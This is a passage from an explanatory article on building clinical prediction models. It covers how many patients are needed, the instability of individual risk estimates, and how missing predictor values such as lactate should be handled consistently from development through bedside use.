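| Random forest, shallow | 75 | 0.08 | 0.97 (0.60 to 1.42) | 40% | 42 points |
| Random forest, shallow | 456 | 0.04 | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.09) | 0% | 21 points |
| Random forest, deep | 75 | 0.10 | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.75) | 0% | 57 points |
| Random forest, deep | 456 | 0.07 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) | 0% | 52 points |

With 456 women, logistic regression has an average slope of 0.89, almost exactly what the formula predicts. But only about a third of the simulated models have a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, so meeting the minimum sample size does not guarantee a well-calibrated model. A Bayesian form of penalised regression does best on this measure, with a 50% chance of a slope in that range. If the developers accept a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, its chance rises to 70%, and would reach 90% with about 1,000 women.

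The deep random forest improves little with six times as many women, probably because deep trees keep splitting until each prediction rests on very few patients. The shallow forest becomes more stable with more data, but its trees are too coarse to identify the women at highest and lowest risk, so its predictions stay too close to the average. Its slope was good at 75 women only because overfitting happened to offset this fault. The simulated outcomes came from a logistic equation, which gave regression an advantage. Outcomes that depended on many interactions between predictors could have given the forests an advantage instead.

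Extra predictors can make a model much worse when the sample is small. When Riley and colleagues added ten useless predictors to the logistic regression with 75 women, the average slope fell from 0.45 to 0.17. The average interval for one woman's risk widened from 66 to 94 percentage points, nearly the full range of possible risks.

Net benefit would not have revealed these problems. Even with 75 women, most methods achieved about 90% of the reference model's net benefit. Treating everyone would have achieved 88%, because the decision threshold of 50% was well below the average risk of 68%.

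### How uncertain one patient's risk is

The last column of the table shows instability, which the usual performance measures don't capture. A model that is well calibrated on average can still be very unstable for particular patients.

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express instability as a number of patients. Suppose a doctor could find some patients exactly like the one in the consulting room and simply count how many had the event. The effective sample size is how many the doctor would need for that count to be as precise as the model's prediction:

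N* = p(1 − p) / Var(p̂)

Here p is the patient's risk, and Var(p̂) is the variance of the prediction across models built from different samples. Developers estimate this variance by bootstrapping, with at least 200 simulated or resampled datasets.

For standard logistic regression, a typical effective sample size is about n/(P + 1). In the invented cohort, this is 2,000/21, or about 95. If a patient's predicted risk is 10%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Because the hospital's threshold is also 10%, a model built on a different 2,000 admissions could easily have led to the opposite decision for this patient.

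Thomassen and colleagues calculated effective sample sizes for five models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built all five from the same 23,034 US patients in GUSTO, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 353 | 3 |
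| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

In 17,796 patients from other countries, the models performed almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 and a calibration slope between 0.96 and 1.04. But with an effective sample size of 4, a predicted risk of 10% has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Thomassen and colleagues used the default settings for the random forest, so a carefully tuned one might do better. Calculating the effective sample size also requires assuming that the model is correct, and it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing one kind of model over another. This uncertainty can also be large, since the five models often gave the same patient quite different risks.

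### Guarantees and wrong assumptions

The original Riley criteria give the sample size needed for a good result on average. If the hospital collected 4,400 admissions, the expected slope would be 0.9, but about half of possible datasets of that size would produce a model with a slope below that. Shamsutdinova and colleagues prefer an assurance criterion, under which the model must reach the target in, say, 80% of possible datasets.

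Their R package, pmsims, finds the sample size that meets this criterion. It generates artificial datasets of different sizes, builds a model on each and estimates a learning curve, which shows how performance changes with sample size. A statistical method called a Gaussian process fits the curve and directs most simulations to sizes near the likely answer, which saves computing time. The package reports the smallest size at which 80% of models reach the target.

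Different tools can still give very different answers. For a logistic regression with 10 predictors, an event fraction of 6.3% and an AUROC of 0.82, the estimates that Shamsutdinova and colleagues collected ranged from about 200 to 6,000 patients. Much of this spread is due to the tools having different targets, such as AUROC, calibration or average error. But even when two packages both targeted a slope of 0.9 with assurance, pmsims gave 3,510 patients and samplesizedev gave 940. Their estimates were much closer on two other examples. Developers should therefore report the target and the software along with the number. Current tools also handle patients grouped within hospitals poorly and offer little help with missing values, which further increase the number of patients needed.

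A sample size calculation depends on the AUROC assumed for the model, and assuming too high a value can leave the study with too few patients. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*. They planned a model to predict acute kidney injury in intensive care from six predictors. An earlier study suggested an AUROC of 0.78, for which the Riley criteria require 342 patients. The actual AUROC was 0.67, for which the criteria require 994.

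Legha and colleagues suggest checking the model while recruitment continues. They simulated this with existing records, adding 100 patients at a time in random order and using bootstrapping to correct for optimism at each stage. The calibration slope reached 0.9 at 1,100 patients. Individual risk estimates became stable at 1,800, where stable meant that the 95% interval was on average no wider than 10 percentage points and the prediction was on average at most 5 points from the further end of its interval. Allowing one predictor to have a curved relationship with the outcome raised the number needed for the slope from 1,100 to 1,700. The method can also avoid unnecessary recruitment, because developers who had pessimistically assumed an AUROC of 0.60 would have planned for 2,931 patients and could have stopped much earlier. It is less useful to a hospital with a fixed set of old records,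 although the same checks can show how unstable the finished model is.

### What researchers do in practice

Few developers work out how many patients they need. Tsegaye and colleagues reviewed 36 cancer studies from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and only one justified its sample size. The reviewers could calculate the minimum for 17 studies, using the formula for logistic regression. Of these, 5 met the minimum, 3 had enough patients to estimate the overall risk but not to limit overfitting, and 9 met none of the criteria. The median shortfall was 302 events, while the studies that reported how many events they used for training had a median of 87.

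The true shortfall is probably larger, because machine learning needs more data than the formula implies and the reviewers had to use each study's own AUROC, which may have been too high. When they assumed 15% of the maximum R² instead, only 3 of the 17 studies met the minimum. The review covers one month of research in one specialty, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Splitting the data into training and test sets worsened the shortage but was not the main cause. If every study had trained its model on all its patients, the median shortfall would still have been 265 events. In the invented cohort, setting aside a fifth of the patients for testing would leave 1,600 for development and lower the expected slope from 0.80 to 0.77. Riley and colleagues recommend using all the data to build the model and resampling to test it.

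### What to do when there are too few patients

The easiest remedy is to consider fewer predictors. The hospital could cut its 20 parameters to 9, using earlier studies and doctors' knowledge of which predictors matter. It should not use its own data to see which ones are related to death, because that brings back the overfitting it is trying to avoid. It can combine closely related predictors into one, as long as it does so without looking at the outcome. Cutting parameters may also discard useful information. If dropping 11 parameters lowered R² from 0.04 to 0.035, the 2,000 patients would support only 7 parameters, and the developers would have to cut again.

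Penalised regression shrinks the predictors' weights towards zero. Ordinary logistic regression finds the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. Ridge regression maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty of λ × Σb², where Σb² is the sum of the squared weights. The lasso uses a penalty of λ × Σ|b| instead, which can reduce some weights to exactly zero and so remove those predictors. A larger λ shrinks the weights more.

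Developers must estimate λ from the same small dataset. If the predictors look unusually strong by chance, the estimated λ will be too small just when the model needs a lot of shrinkage. This explains the lasso's results with 75 women, where the average slope was close to 1 but individual models ranged from useless to giving predictions far too close to the average risk. Martin and colleagues tested penalised methods on simulated samples that met the Riley criteria. Even in these samples, penalisation reduced overfitting on average but made performance vary more from one sample to the next. They recommend using it in addition to an adequate sample, and other work has found that the variation is greatest when events are few.

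Pooling records from several hospitals adds real information. Three hospitals like the invented one would have 6,000 admissions and 300 deaths, enough for all 20 parameters. But patients in the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so 6,000 patients from three hospitals may provide less information than 6,000 from many. If the hospitals record things differently, the model may also learn to identify the hospital, as the covid-19 image models identified their sources.

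Updating an existing model needs far fewer patients, because most of the parameters have already been estimated. If the hospital adopts a published model and changes only the intercept, it needs just enough patients to estimate its overall death rate. It can also multiply all the old weights by one constant, which counts as a single parameter. Adding lactate would make two, and at an R² of 0.04 the shrinkage criterion for two parameters requires only 440 patients, so the 2,000 admissions would be ample. This works only if a suitable model exists, the hospital records its predictors, and their relative importance is similar in the hospital's patients.

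Pretrained tabular models are a newer option. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on a huge number of artificial tables. It takes the records and outcomes of past patients as input, together with the new patient's values, and outputs a prediction without fitting new weights for each hospital. Its training builds in general patterns of how columns in a table tend to be related, which can make up for some of the shortage of data, as a penalty does.

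TabPFN's pretraining contains no information about how lactate relates to death in this hospital, so the model still has to learn that from only 100 deaths. The Riley formula does not apply to TabPFN because P, the number of candidate predictor parameters, has no clear meaning for it. Developers can instead use TabPFN in step 6 of the 2025 framework and compare it with penalised regression on simulated cohorts of 2,000 patients. The comparison should cover calibration and the uncertainty intervals around individual predictions as well as the AUROC, because models with similar AUROCs can differ considerably in other ways, as the heart attack models did.

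### When more patients stop helping

Some databases hold more patients than a model needs. Learning curves usually rise steeply at first and then flatten, so a developer with a million records may gain almost nothing from the last 900,000. Legha and colleagues had data on 20,413 intensive care patients, but with 1,800 of them a logistic regression with six predictors met all their criteria, including stable risk estimates for individuals. Shamsutdinova and colleagues collected sample size estimates for machine learning that ranged from 2,000 patients to tens of thousands, although some of the health databases used to produce them held up to a million.

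Using fewer patients saves computing time, and it lets developers keep only the most recent years or check a larger share of the outcomes by hand. Rare outcomes need more caution, because a million records contain only 1,000 events at an event fraction of 0.1%.

Where the curve flattens also depends on what it measures. AUROC often levels off early, while individual patients' predicted risks are still changing. The one study in the cancer review that justified its sample size used a learning curve. Its developers reported that the gap between training and validation error became steady above 200 patients, and they trained their model on 399. But a steady gap can still be large, and a curve for overall error cannot show whether 399 patients are enough to predict an individual patient's risk reliably.

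## Why clinical data are missing and what each remedy does

The sample size formulas assume that every patient has a value for every predictor. Hospital records are rarely that complete, because doctors order tests for only some patients, laboratories lose samples, and people miss appointments. The right remedy depends on why the values are missing and on whether new patients will also have missing values.

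### Three mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing values by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if that chance is the same for every patient. Gravesteijn, Sewalt and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Prediction Research*, give the example of a lost batch of blood samples.

Values are missing at random (MAR) if their chance of being missing depends only on information in the records. For example, patients with milder head injuries are less likely to have a CT scan. The missing scans are MAR if the records contain a severity score and, among patients with the same score, the chance of having a scan doesn't depend on what it would show. The name is confusing because the gaps follow a pattern, but the recorded data explain that pattern.

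Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if their chance of being missing depends on something not in the records, often the missing value itself. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) describe a patient whose clinician does not measure lactate, expecting it to be normal.

Developers can check for MCAR by fitting a regression that predicts whether a value is missing. If age or blood pressure predicts the gaps, the values are not MCAR. But no test can distinguish MAR from MNAR, because doing so would require the missing values. Gravesteijn and colleagues suggest making MAR more plausible by using extra recorded variables, such as an overall injury score, when filling the gaps. *Overcoming Missing Data* (2025), a review of models that predict cardiovascular risk in type 2 diabetes, found that 40 of 51 development studies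 reported missing values, but only four described the mechanism behind them.

### When a missing test is itself a sign

Suppose 91 of the 1,400 patients with a lactate result in the invented cohort die (6.5%), compared with 9 of the 600 without one (1.5%), a wider difference than in the earlier example. Doctors order the test mostly for patients who look ill, so the absence of a result suggests that the doctor was not worried. This is called informative missingness. A model whose only predictor is whether the patient has a lactate result would have an AUROC of 0.61.

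Hospitals can be very selective about which patients they test. *Serum lactate upon emergency department arrival* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2018) studied 61,151 adults admitted through a South Korean emergency department. Only 14,015 (23%) had a lactate result from their first three hours. Patients who were not fully alert had 2.4 times the odds of getting the test, after adjustment for other signs of illness. In *Age-adjusted and Expanded Lactate Thresholds as Predictors of All-Cause Mortality* (2020), doctors measured lactate in only 6% of the patients who came to the emergency department.

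The decision to order a test can be more informative than the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common types of laboratory test in *Biases in electronic health record data*. Groenwold (2020), summarising their findings in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, reports that for many of these tests, the time at which a doctor requested the test predicted death within three years better than the result did.

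How much a model gains from knowing that a value is missing depends on its other predictors. Park and colleagues adjusted for what doctors could see before ordering lactate, including blood pressure, consciousness and other blood results. After this adjustment, death rates with and without the test differed by only 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.3). A model that contains those predictors might therefore gain little from recording that lactate was missing. This evidence is indirect, because the difference would also have narrowed if the test helped to save lives.

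A missing value can also be a sign that a patient is seriously ill. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a patient whose severe brain injury prevents them from telling staff whether they take blood thinners. Other values are missing because of a patient's circumstances. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) points out that people in poverty may have more missing data because they cannot afford to travel to appointments.

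### Dropping incomplete patients

Complete-case analysis uses only the patients who have a value for every predictor. Many statistical programs do this automatically. In the cohort, it leaves the 1,400 patients with a lactate result, 6.5% of whom died, so the average predicted risk rises from 5% to 6.5%. If the hospital then began to measure lactate in everyone and the average prediction stayed at 6.5%, the model would predict 130 deaths in 2,000 admissions when only 100 occurred, an O:E ratio of 0.77.

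As in the earlier example, the error would be smaller if the other predictors reflected what made doctors order the test. Catoire and colleagues also show that complete-case analysis can give accurate predictions under any missingness mechanism, as long as new patients have complete data for the same reasons as the original patients. The tested patients in the cohort do have an average risk of 6.5%, but the model's predictions are inaccurate when the hospital applies it to other patients.

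Complete-case analysis also wastes data. Suppose that, instead of lactate, five predictors are each missing in 10% of patients, independently of one another. Only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of patients would have all five, so the developers would lose the other 41%. They would have about 1,180 admissions and 59 deaths left, and the expected calibration slope would fall from 0.80 to about 0.71. In practice, the loss is usually smaller because gaps often overlap. For example, a patient who has no blood sample lacks every blood result.

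A study that includes only patients with plenty of data will tend to select the sickest, much like one that requires a lactate result. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients.

### Filling the gaps

Imputation keeps the incomplete patients by estimating their missing values. The simplest method gives each of them the mean of the measured values, or the median if a few extreme values distort the mean. This creates an artificial spike in the middle of the distribution and usually makes the predictor's relationship with the outcome look weaker than it is. The mean is also a poor guess for the 600 patients in the cohort, since it comes from sicker patients. If a patient has an earlier measurement, developers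 can instead carry that value forward, which assumes it has not changed.

Regression imputation estimates a missing value from the patient's other values. The developers fit an equation to the patients who have a lactate result, for example lactate = 0.2 + 0.02 × heart rate. A patient with no lactate result and a heart rate of 90 is then assigned a lactate of 2.0. All patients with missing lactate and the same heart rate get the same value, so the filled values vary less than real ones would.

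Multiple imputation adds realistic variation. The usual version, multiple imputation by chained equations, works as follows:

1. Fill every gap with a provisional value, such as one drawn at random from the patients who have a measurement.
2. Take one incomplete predictor, such as lactate. Among patients with a measured value, fit a regression that predicts it from the other variables.
3. Replace each provisional lactate with a random draw from the range of values that the regression makes plausible for that patient. The draw also allows for uncertainty in the regression itself.
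4. Do the same for the next incomplete predictor, using the new lactate values, and go through all the incomplete predictors several times.
5. Repeat the whole process to produce several completed datasets, build the prediction model on each, and average the weights.

A set of formulas known as Rubin's rules combines the results. The variance of an averaged weight is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where m is the number of datasets, W is the average variance within a dataset and B is the variance of the weight between datasets. If m is 30, W is 0.010 and B is 0.004, the standard error is √0.0141, or 0.12. Leaving out B would give 0.10, as if the developers had measured every value. Park and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of datasets should at least match the percentage of incomplete patients, which means 30 for the cohort.

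Developers cannot average decision trees the way they average regression weights, because each dataset may produce a tree with different splits. Digitale and colleagues instead built 30 models and averaged their predicted risks.

Random forest imputation replaces the regression in step 2 with a random forest. In the version that Digitale and colleagues used, the software finds patients with a measured lactate who fall in the same final group of a tree as the patient whose lactate is missing, and copies the value from one of them, chosen at random. This can capture curved relationships and interactions that a simple regression would miss, but it takes much more computing time.

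### Using the gaps as information

A missing indicator is an extra predictor that equals 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. The developers still need to fill the gap with a number, but in a logistic regression any fixed number gives the same predictions because the indicator's weight adjusts to compensate. In the cohort, the odds of death without a lactate result are about a fifth of the odds with one, and the indicator can capture this difference with one parameter. The model uses the same weights for the other predictors whether or not lactate is missing, unless the developers add more parameters.

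In *Missing data and prediction*, Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018) propose pattern submodels, which are separate models for each combination of missing predictors. Each model uses only the patients with that combination and leaves out the predictors they lack. Every weight can therefore differ between models, but some models may have too little data. The cohort would need one model for the 1,400 patients with lactate and another for the 600 without. If lactate has one parameter, the second model would have to estimate the other 19 from 9 deaths. Five incomplete predictors can produce up to 32 patterns, although usually only some occur.

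The developers could instead fit the model without lactate to all 2,000 patients. It would have 100 deaths to learn from, but its average prediction would be 5%. That would be too high for the untested patients unless the other predictors explain why they had no test.

Gradient-boosted trees build a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Many versions accept missing values directly. When a tree splits patients by whether their lactate is above 2.5, for example, the algorithm tries putting the patients without a result on each side and keeps the choice that fits the outcomes better. In the cohort, it would probably put them with the low-lactate patients.

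| Remedy | What accurate predictions depend on | What a new patient with a gap requires |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | New patients are complete for the same reasons as the old ones, or the other predictors explain the gaps | The model cannot score the patient without another remedy |
| Mean or median filling | Patients with gaps resemble the average patient | The stored mean or median |
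| Regression imputation | MAR and a suitable equation | The stored equation |
| Multiple imputation | MAR and suitable equations | Usually the development data and enough computing power |
| Random forest imputation | MAR and enough data | A stored forest, which few packages can apply to new patients |
| Missing indicator | The reasons for gaps stay the same | A placeholder value |
| Pattern submodels | The reasons for gaps stay the same, and each pattern has enough patients | The model for that pattern |
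| Gradient-boosted trees | The reasons for gaps stay the same | Nothing extra |

### Why advice on causes and effects does not carry over

Much of the standard advice on missing data comes from research that estimates causal effects, such as how much a treatment lowers the risk of death. This research requires unbiased weights and accurate standard errors, and the usual recommendation is multiple imputation, which assumes that data are missing at random (MAR). A prediction model must give accurate risks for new patients, which it can do even if its weights are biased.

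Catoire and colleagues explain the difference by separating two risks that a model could estimate:

- the risk given the patient's known values, Pr(Y | X_obs)
- the risk given the known values and the pattern of gaps, Pr(Y | X_obs, M)

A model can estimate the risk of outcome Y from the known values alone, P(Y | X_obs), or from the known values and the record of which values are missing, P(Y | X_obs, M). Suppose the hospital knows only that a patient has no lactate result. The first risk is 5%, the average for all patients, and the second is 1.5%, the average for patients with no lactate result. Multiple imputation without indicators is meant to estimate the first, which generally requires an assumption such as missing at random (MAR), because the records cannot show how lactate relates to death in patients whose lactate nobody measured. Missing indicators, pattern submodels and boosted trees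 are meant to estimate the second. Developers can estimate it under any missingness mechanism, given enough data and a flexible enough model, because past records show both which values were missing and what happened to the patients.

A filled-in value doesn't have to be accurate to be useful for prediction. *Missing Data Imputation for Prediction* shows that filling gaps before fitting a model works if the filled values are as easy as possible to tell apart from real ones. For example, a lactate of −1 is impossible, but it lets a decision tree separate the untested patients from everyone else. The same value would badly distort an estimate of lactate's effect.

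Using missing values as a predictor is risky if doctors change how they order tests. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients, about half of whom lacked the only recorded predictor. Whether it was missing depended on a second, unrecorded risk factor. A model with an indicator for missing values had an AUROC of 0.70 in similar patients, better than the 0.66 of a model built and tested on complete data. When values were missing at random in new patients, its AUROC fell to 0.54. When every new patient had a measurement, the AUROC was 0.66, but the predicted risks were on average 10 percentage points too high. The model might cause such a change, because a doctor who learns that it uses cholesterol may start ordering more cholesterol tests. Groenwold thinks this is less likely if the model runs inside the record system and doctors do not see its inputs.

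The advice also differs because of how the outcome is used. For estimating effects, the imputation model in multiple imputation should include the outcome. Otherwise the filled-in lactate values will be too weakly related to death, which biases the estimated effect towards zero. But when a hospital scores a new patient, the outcome is not yet known. This can change even the missingness mechanism. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* that gaps that depend on the outcome can be MAR in old records, where the outcome is known, and MNAR for a new patient.

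Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, compared imputation with and without the outcome on simulated datasets of 10,000 patients, half for development and half for testing. When new patients had missing data, models were better calibrated if developers had left the outcome out of the imputation during development. When new patients had complete data, multiple imputation worked better with the outcome included.

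Regression imputation should never include the outcome as a predictor. Suppose two patients whose lactate was not measured are identical except that one died. The regression equation might assign a lactate of 3.5 to the patient who died and 2.0 to the survivor. A model trained on these values would then learn a stronger link between lactate and death than exists. Multiple imputation avoids this by adding random variation.

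Using the outcome to impute missing predictors can also distort a test of the model. In Groenwold's simulation, multiple imputation kept an AUROC of 0.66 even when half of the new patients had lost their only predictor at random. This was possible only because the imputation model included those patients' outcomes. A hospital could not reproduce the result with patients whose outcomes are still unknown.

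### How missing values raise the number of patients needed

Imputation recovers only part of the lost information, so a dataset with gaps needs more patients than the standard formulas give. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated logistic regression models with 10 predictors and an event fraction of 20%, for which the Riley criteria require 897 patients. With complete data, 53% of models had a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, compared with fewer than 40% of models when 40% to 60% of patients lacked at least one value.

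When 40% of patients had incomplete data, 25% more patients were enough to bring the loss of AUROC close to that seen with complete data for most types of imputation. When 60% had incomplete data, models that used multiple imputation needed twice as many patients to achieve a good calibration slope as often as models with complete data. The lasso kept the typical slope above 0.9 without extra patients, but the slope still varied widely between individual models.

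Martin and colleagues recommend adding the expected missing data to the 2025 simulation framework. Developers remove values from each simulated development dataset in the pattern they expect, then fill them in with the method they plan to use. If new patients will also have missing values, developers also remove values from the simulated target population and fill them in with the imputation models from the development data.

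In their two applied examples, they planned a 21-parameter model to predict death in intensive care and assumed that new patients would have complete data. For the first, they copied the pattern of gaps from MIMIC-III, a US intensive care database in which 22% of the data were missing. For the second, they imagined developers with no patient records. They used published averages, treated the continuous predictors as independent, and assumed that 20% of the data were missing not at random. The Riley criteria gave a sample size of 2,836 patients for both examples.

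| Patients | Gaps based on | Median slope, complete-case analysis | Median slope, imputation methods | Chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,836 | MIMIC-III | 0.85 | 0.88 to 0.89 | Below 45% |
| 2,836 | Published summaries | 0.83 | 0.86 to 0.87 | Below 40% |
| 4,254 | MIMIC-III | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 | 56% to 73% |
| 4,254 | Published summaries | Not above 0.9 | Above 0.9 | Above 50%, except complete-case analysis |

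With 5,672 patients in the MIMIC-III example, the chance of a good slope was above 70% for every method except complete-case analysis. With 2,836 patients, a model built on complete data had a median slope of 0.89, about the same as the models that used imputation. Most of the extra patients in this example therefore serve to make a good slope likely in any single dataset, rather than to make up for missing values.

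If developers cannot run the simulation, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the number from the standard formula by 1 minus the proportion missing, which in their simulations was the share of patients with at least one missing value. For the invented cohort, 4,400/0.7 is about 6,300 admissions, of which about 310 would end in death. That is probably more than the hospital needs, because only lactate has missing values, while in the simulations all ten predictors had them.

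## Comparing imputation methods for a model that will be used in the clinic

A method for missing data must work on the old records, where the developers have thousands of patients and know every outcome. It must also work at the bedside, where the software has one patient whose outcome is unknown. Developers can choose a method in six steps:

1. Decide with the clinicians whether the finished model will accept missing values.
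2. List the methods that can fill a gap for a single new patient.
3. Build the model with each method, repeating the imputation from scratch in every resample used for internal validation.
4. Compare the methods on discrimination, calibration and net benefit, and not on how close the filled values come to the true ones.
5. Check how the results change if values are missing for other reasons.
6. Supply the imputation model together with the prediction model.

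### Whether the model will accept gaps

If the model requires every value, staff must obtain the missing ones before they can see a patient's predicted risk. This is reasonable for a blood pressure reading, which takes a minute. For lactate in the invented cohort, it would mean an extra blood test for 600 of the 2,000 patients, most of whom looked well.

Sometimes staff cannot get a missing value. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018) describes a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The electronic record calculated the risk while the patient was under anaesthesia, so the doctor could not ask the patient for anything missing from the earlier outpatient assessment.

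### Matching development, validation and deployment

How missing values will be handled in the clinic affects how developers should handle them in the development data. Tsvetanova and colleagues (2025) simulated patients with two predictors, one of which was missing in 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. They developed logistic regression models on 50,000 patients and validated them on another 50,000, with an event fraction of 20%.

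They built models using complete-case analysis, mean filling, regression imputation, multiple imputation with or without the outcome, and pattern submodels. They then tested each model with several ways of handling missing values in the validation data. For each way a clinic might handle missing values, they checked which development methods produced an accurate model and which validation methods estimated its performance correctly. The table shows the results for values missing completely at random or missing at random.

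| How the clinic handles gaps | Development methods that kept the model accurate | Validation methods that estimated its performance correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Allows none | Multiple imputation with the outcome, complete-case analysis, pattern submodels | The same three, with small errors for the last two |
| Mean filling | Mean filling | Mean filling |
| Regression imputation | All except mean filling | Regression imputation, pattern submodels |
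| Multiple imputation without the outcome | Multiple imputation without the outcome | Multiple imputation without the outcome |
| Pattern submodels | Pattern submodels | Pattern submodels |

Tsvetanova and colleagues draw two rules from these results. If the clinic will not allow missing values, developers should use multiple imputation that includes the outcome for both development and validation, unless their data are already complete. If the clinic will allow missing values, developers should use the clinic's method for handling them at every stage. The first rule is less reliable when data are missing not at random, because multiple imputation can then give biased estimates of performance.

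A common mismatch is to validate a model with multiple imputation and then use mean filling in the clinic. Suppose measured lactates in the invented cohort average 2.5 mmol/L, the untested patients would have averaged 1.5, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of death by 1.5. Mean filling would then make the predicted odds for a typical untested patient 1.5 times what they should be. A patient with a true risk of 8% would get a prediction of 11.5%, which is above the hospital's 10% threshold. If the other predictors explain who was tested, multiple imputation would fill in values around 1.5, so the error would not show up in the validation. If the developers had used mean filling from the start, the model's other weights could have partly compensated for it.

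Tsvetanova and colleagues checked their results on real patients, using records of 6,600 lung operations at two hospitals in north-west England. Within 90 days, 204 patients (3.1%) died. Lung diffusing capacity, a measure of how well gas passes into the blood, was missing for 18% of patients, and body mass index and creatinine for 9% each. The researchers built models on 100 bootstrap samples and tested them on the original records.

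When the clinic planned to use either regression imputation or multiple imputation, validating with the other one gave similar results. Validating those models with mean filling, complete-case analysis or pattern submodels gave estimates that were quite far off. When the clinic planned to use pattern submodels, validating with any other method gave estimates that were far off. For a model that used mean filling in both development and the clinic, most mismatches in validation made only a small difference. Tsvetanova and colleagues plot the errors and describe their size in words, so it is hard to say how often a mismatch would change a decision about a patient. The registry had removed any variable with more than 20% of its values missing, which may have made the differences smaller.

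The second rule follows partly from how the study defined bias. It treated performance under the clinic's own method as the truth, so a validation that used the same method was unbiased by definition. The finding that models lose accuracy when they are developed with a different method from the clinic's doesn't depend on this definition. In the simulations, that loss was small for several combinations of methods, so using the same method throughout is safe, but it isn't always the only good choice.

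The error in a validation depended mainly on how the researchers handled missing values in the validation data, and much less on how the model's developers had handled missing values in their own data. A hospital that tests someone else's model should therefore fill in missing values the same way its own software will, even if the developers used a different method.

The QRISK models, including QRISK3, have this kind of mismatch between development and use. Their developers included the outcome in multiple imputation, which suits a model that will be used on patients with complete data. But the calculator accepts missing values and replaces them with averages for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, according to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019). Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that a tool for patients with and without missing data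 should ideally have a separate model for each group.

Researchers who test QRISK3 can still handle missing values as the calculator does. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (2025) did this in women who had given birth, filling in missing blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol from age and sex. It treated women with no smoking record as non-smokers and those with no diabetes record as not having diabetes. These assumptions may be wrong for some women, but the test shows how the tool performs when it uses them.

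*Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 models that NICE recommends for use in UK healthcare and found that only three handled missing data consistently from development to use. About half of the development papers (52%) and validation papers (48%) did not report how they handled missing data. Complete-case analysis was the most common method at both stages. In clinical use, 57% of the models required complete data and 43% allowed missing values.

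### Filling a gap for one patient

Regression imputation needs only a stored equation at the bedside, but that equation may require a value that is also missing. If it predicts lactate from heart rate and neither has been recorded, the software needs a second equation or a default value. Developers can avoid this by using only predictors that are always available, such as age and sex, but the imputed values may then be less accurate.

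Multiple imputation is harder to use in the clinic because standard software does not usually provide a final imputation model that developers can store. Sisk and colleagues describe a workaround in which the new patient is added to the development data and the imputation is run again, but privacy rules may prevent the hospital from keeping a copy of those data. Digitale and colleagues found it infeasible to rerun the imputation on their records from 886 children on ventilators, divided into about 50,000 four-hour periods. The R package mice can impute a single new case, but it partly refits the model each time, which they judged too slow for real-time use.

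Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, compared mean filling with two methods designed for this setting. Conditional modelling has a separate equation for each predictor. Joint modelling treats all the predictors as following a multivariate normal distribution, which can be described by their means, standard deviations and correlations. With one missing predictor x and one known predictor z, the best estimate is

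x = mean of x + r × (SD of x / SD of z) × (z − mean of z)

where r is the correlation between them. Suppose lactate has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, heart rate has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.4. The formula then reduces to the regression equation used earlier, lactate = 0.2 + 0.02 × heart rate. The advantage of joint modelling is that the same summary numbers work for any combination of gaps.

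Both methods filled in missing values more accurately than mean imputation, especially when several predictors were missing at once. When only one was missing, the improvement was not always substantial. Nijman and colleagues recommend multiple imputation with either method. But they evaluated the filled-in values, not the predicted risks, so their results do not show that patients would get better predictions.

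Multiple imputation can also show the doctor how much a missing value matters. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), which concerns patients in hospital with covid-19, proposes using the imputation models built during development to fill in missing values for new patients. Five random draws for each missing value give five predicted risks, and the software can report their range along with the average. If a patient's predicted risks ranged from 7% to 14% and the threshold was 10%, the doctor would have a good reason to order the missing test.

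Some pattern submodels have too few patients. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, propose a version for electronic record systems that calculates each submodel's weights from the full model's. Another approach averages the predicted risk over the plausible values of the missing predictor. Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues, in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model*, compare this approach with submodels and chained equations, and argue that researchers should validate a model using missing-data methods that also work for a single patient.

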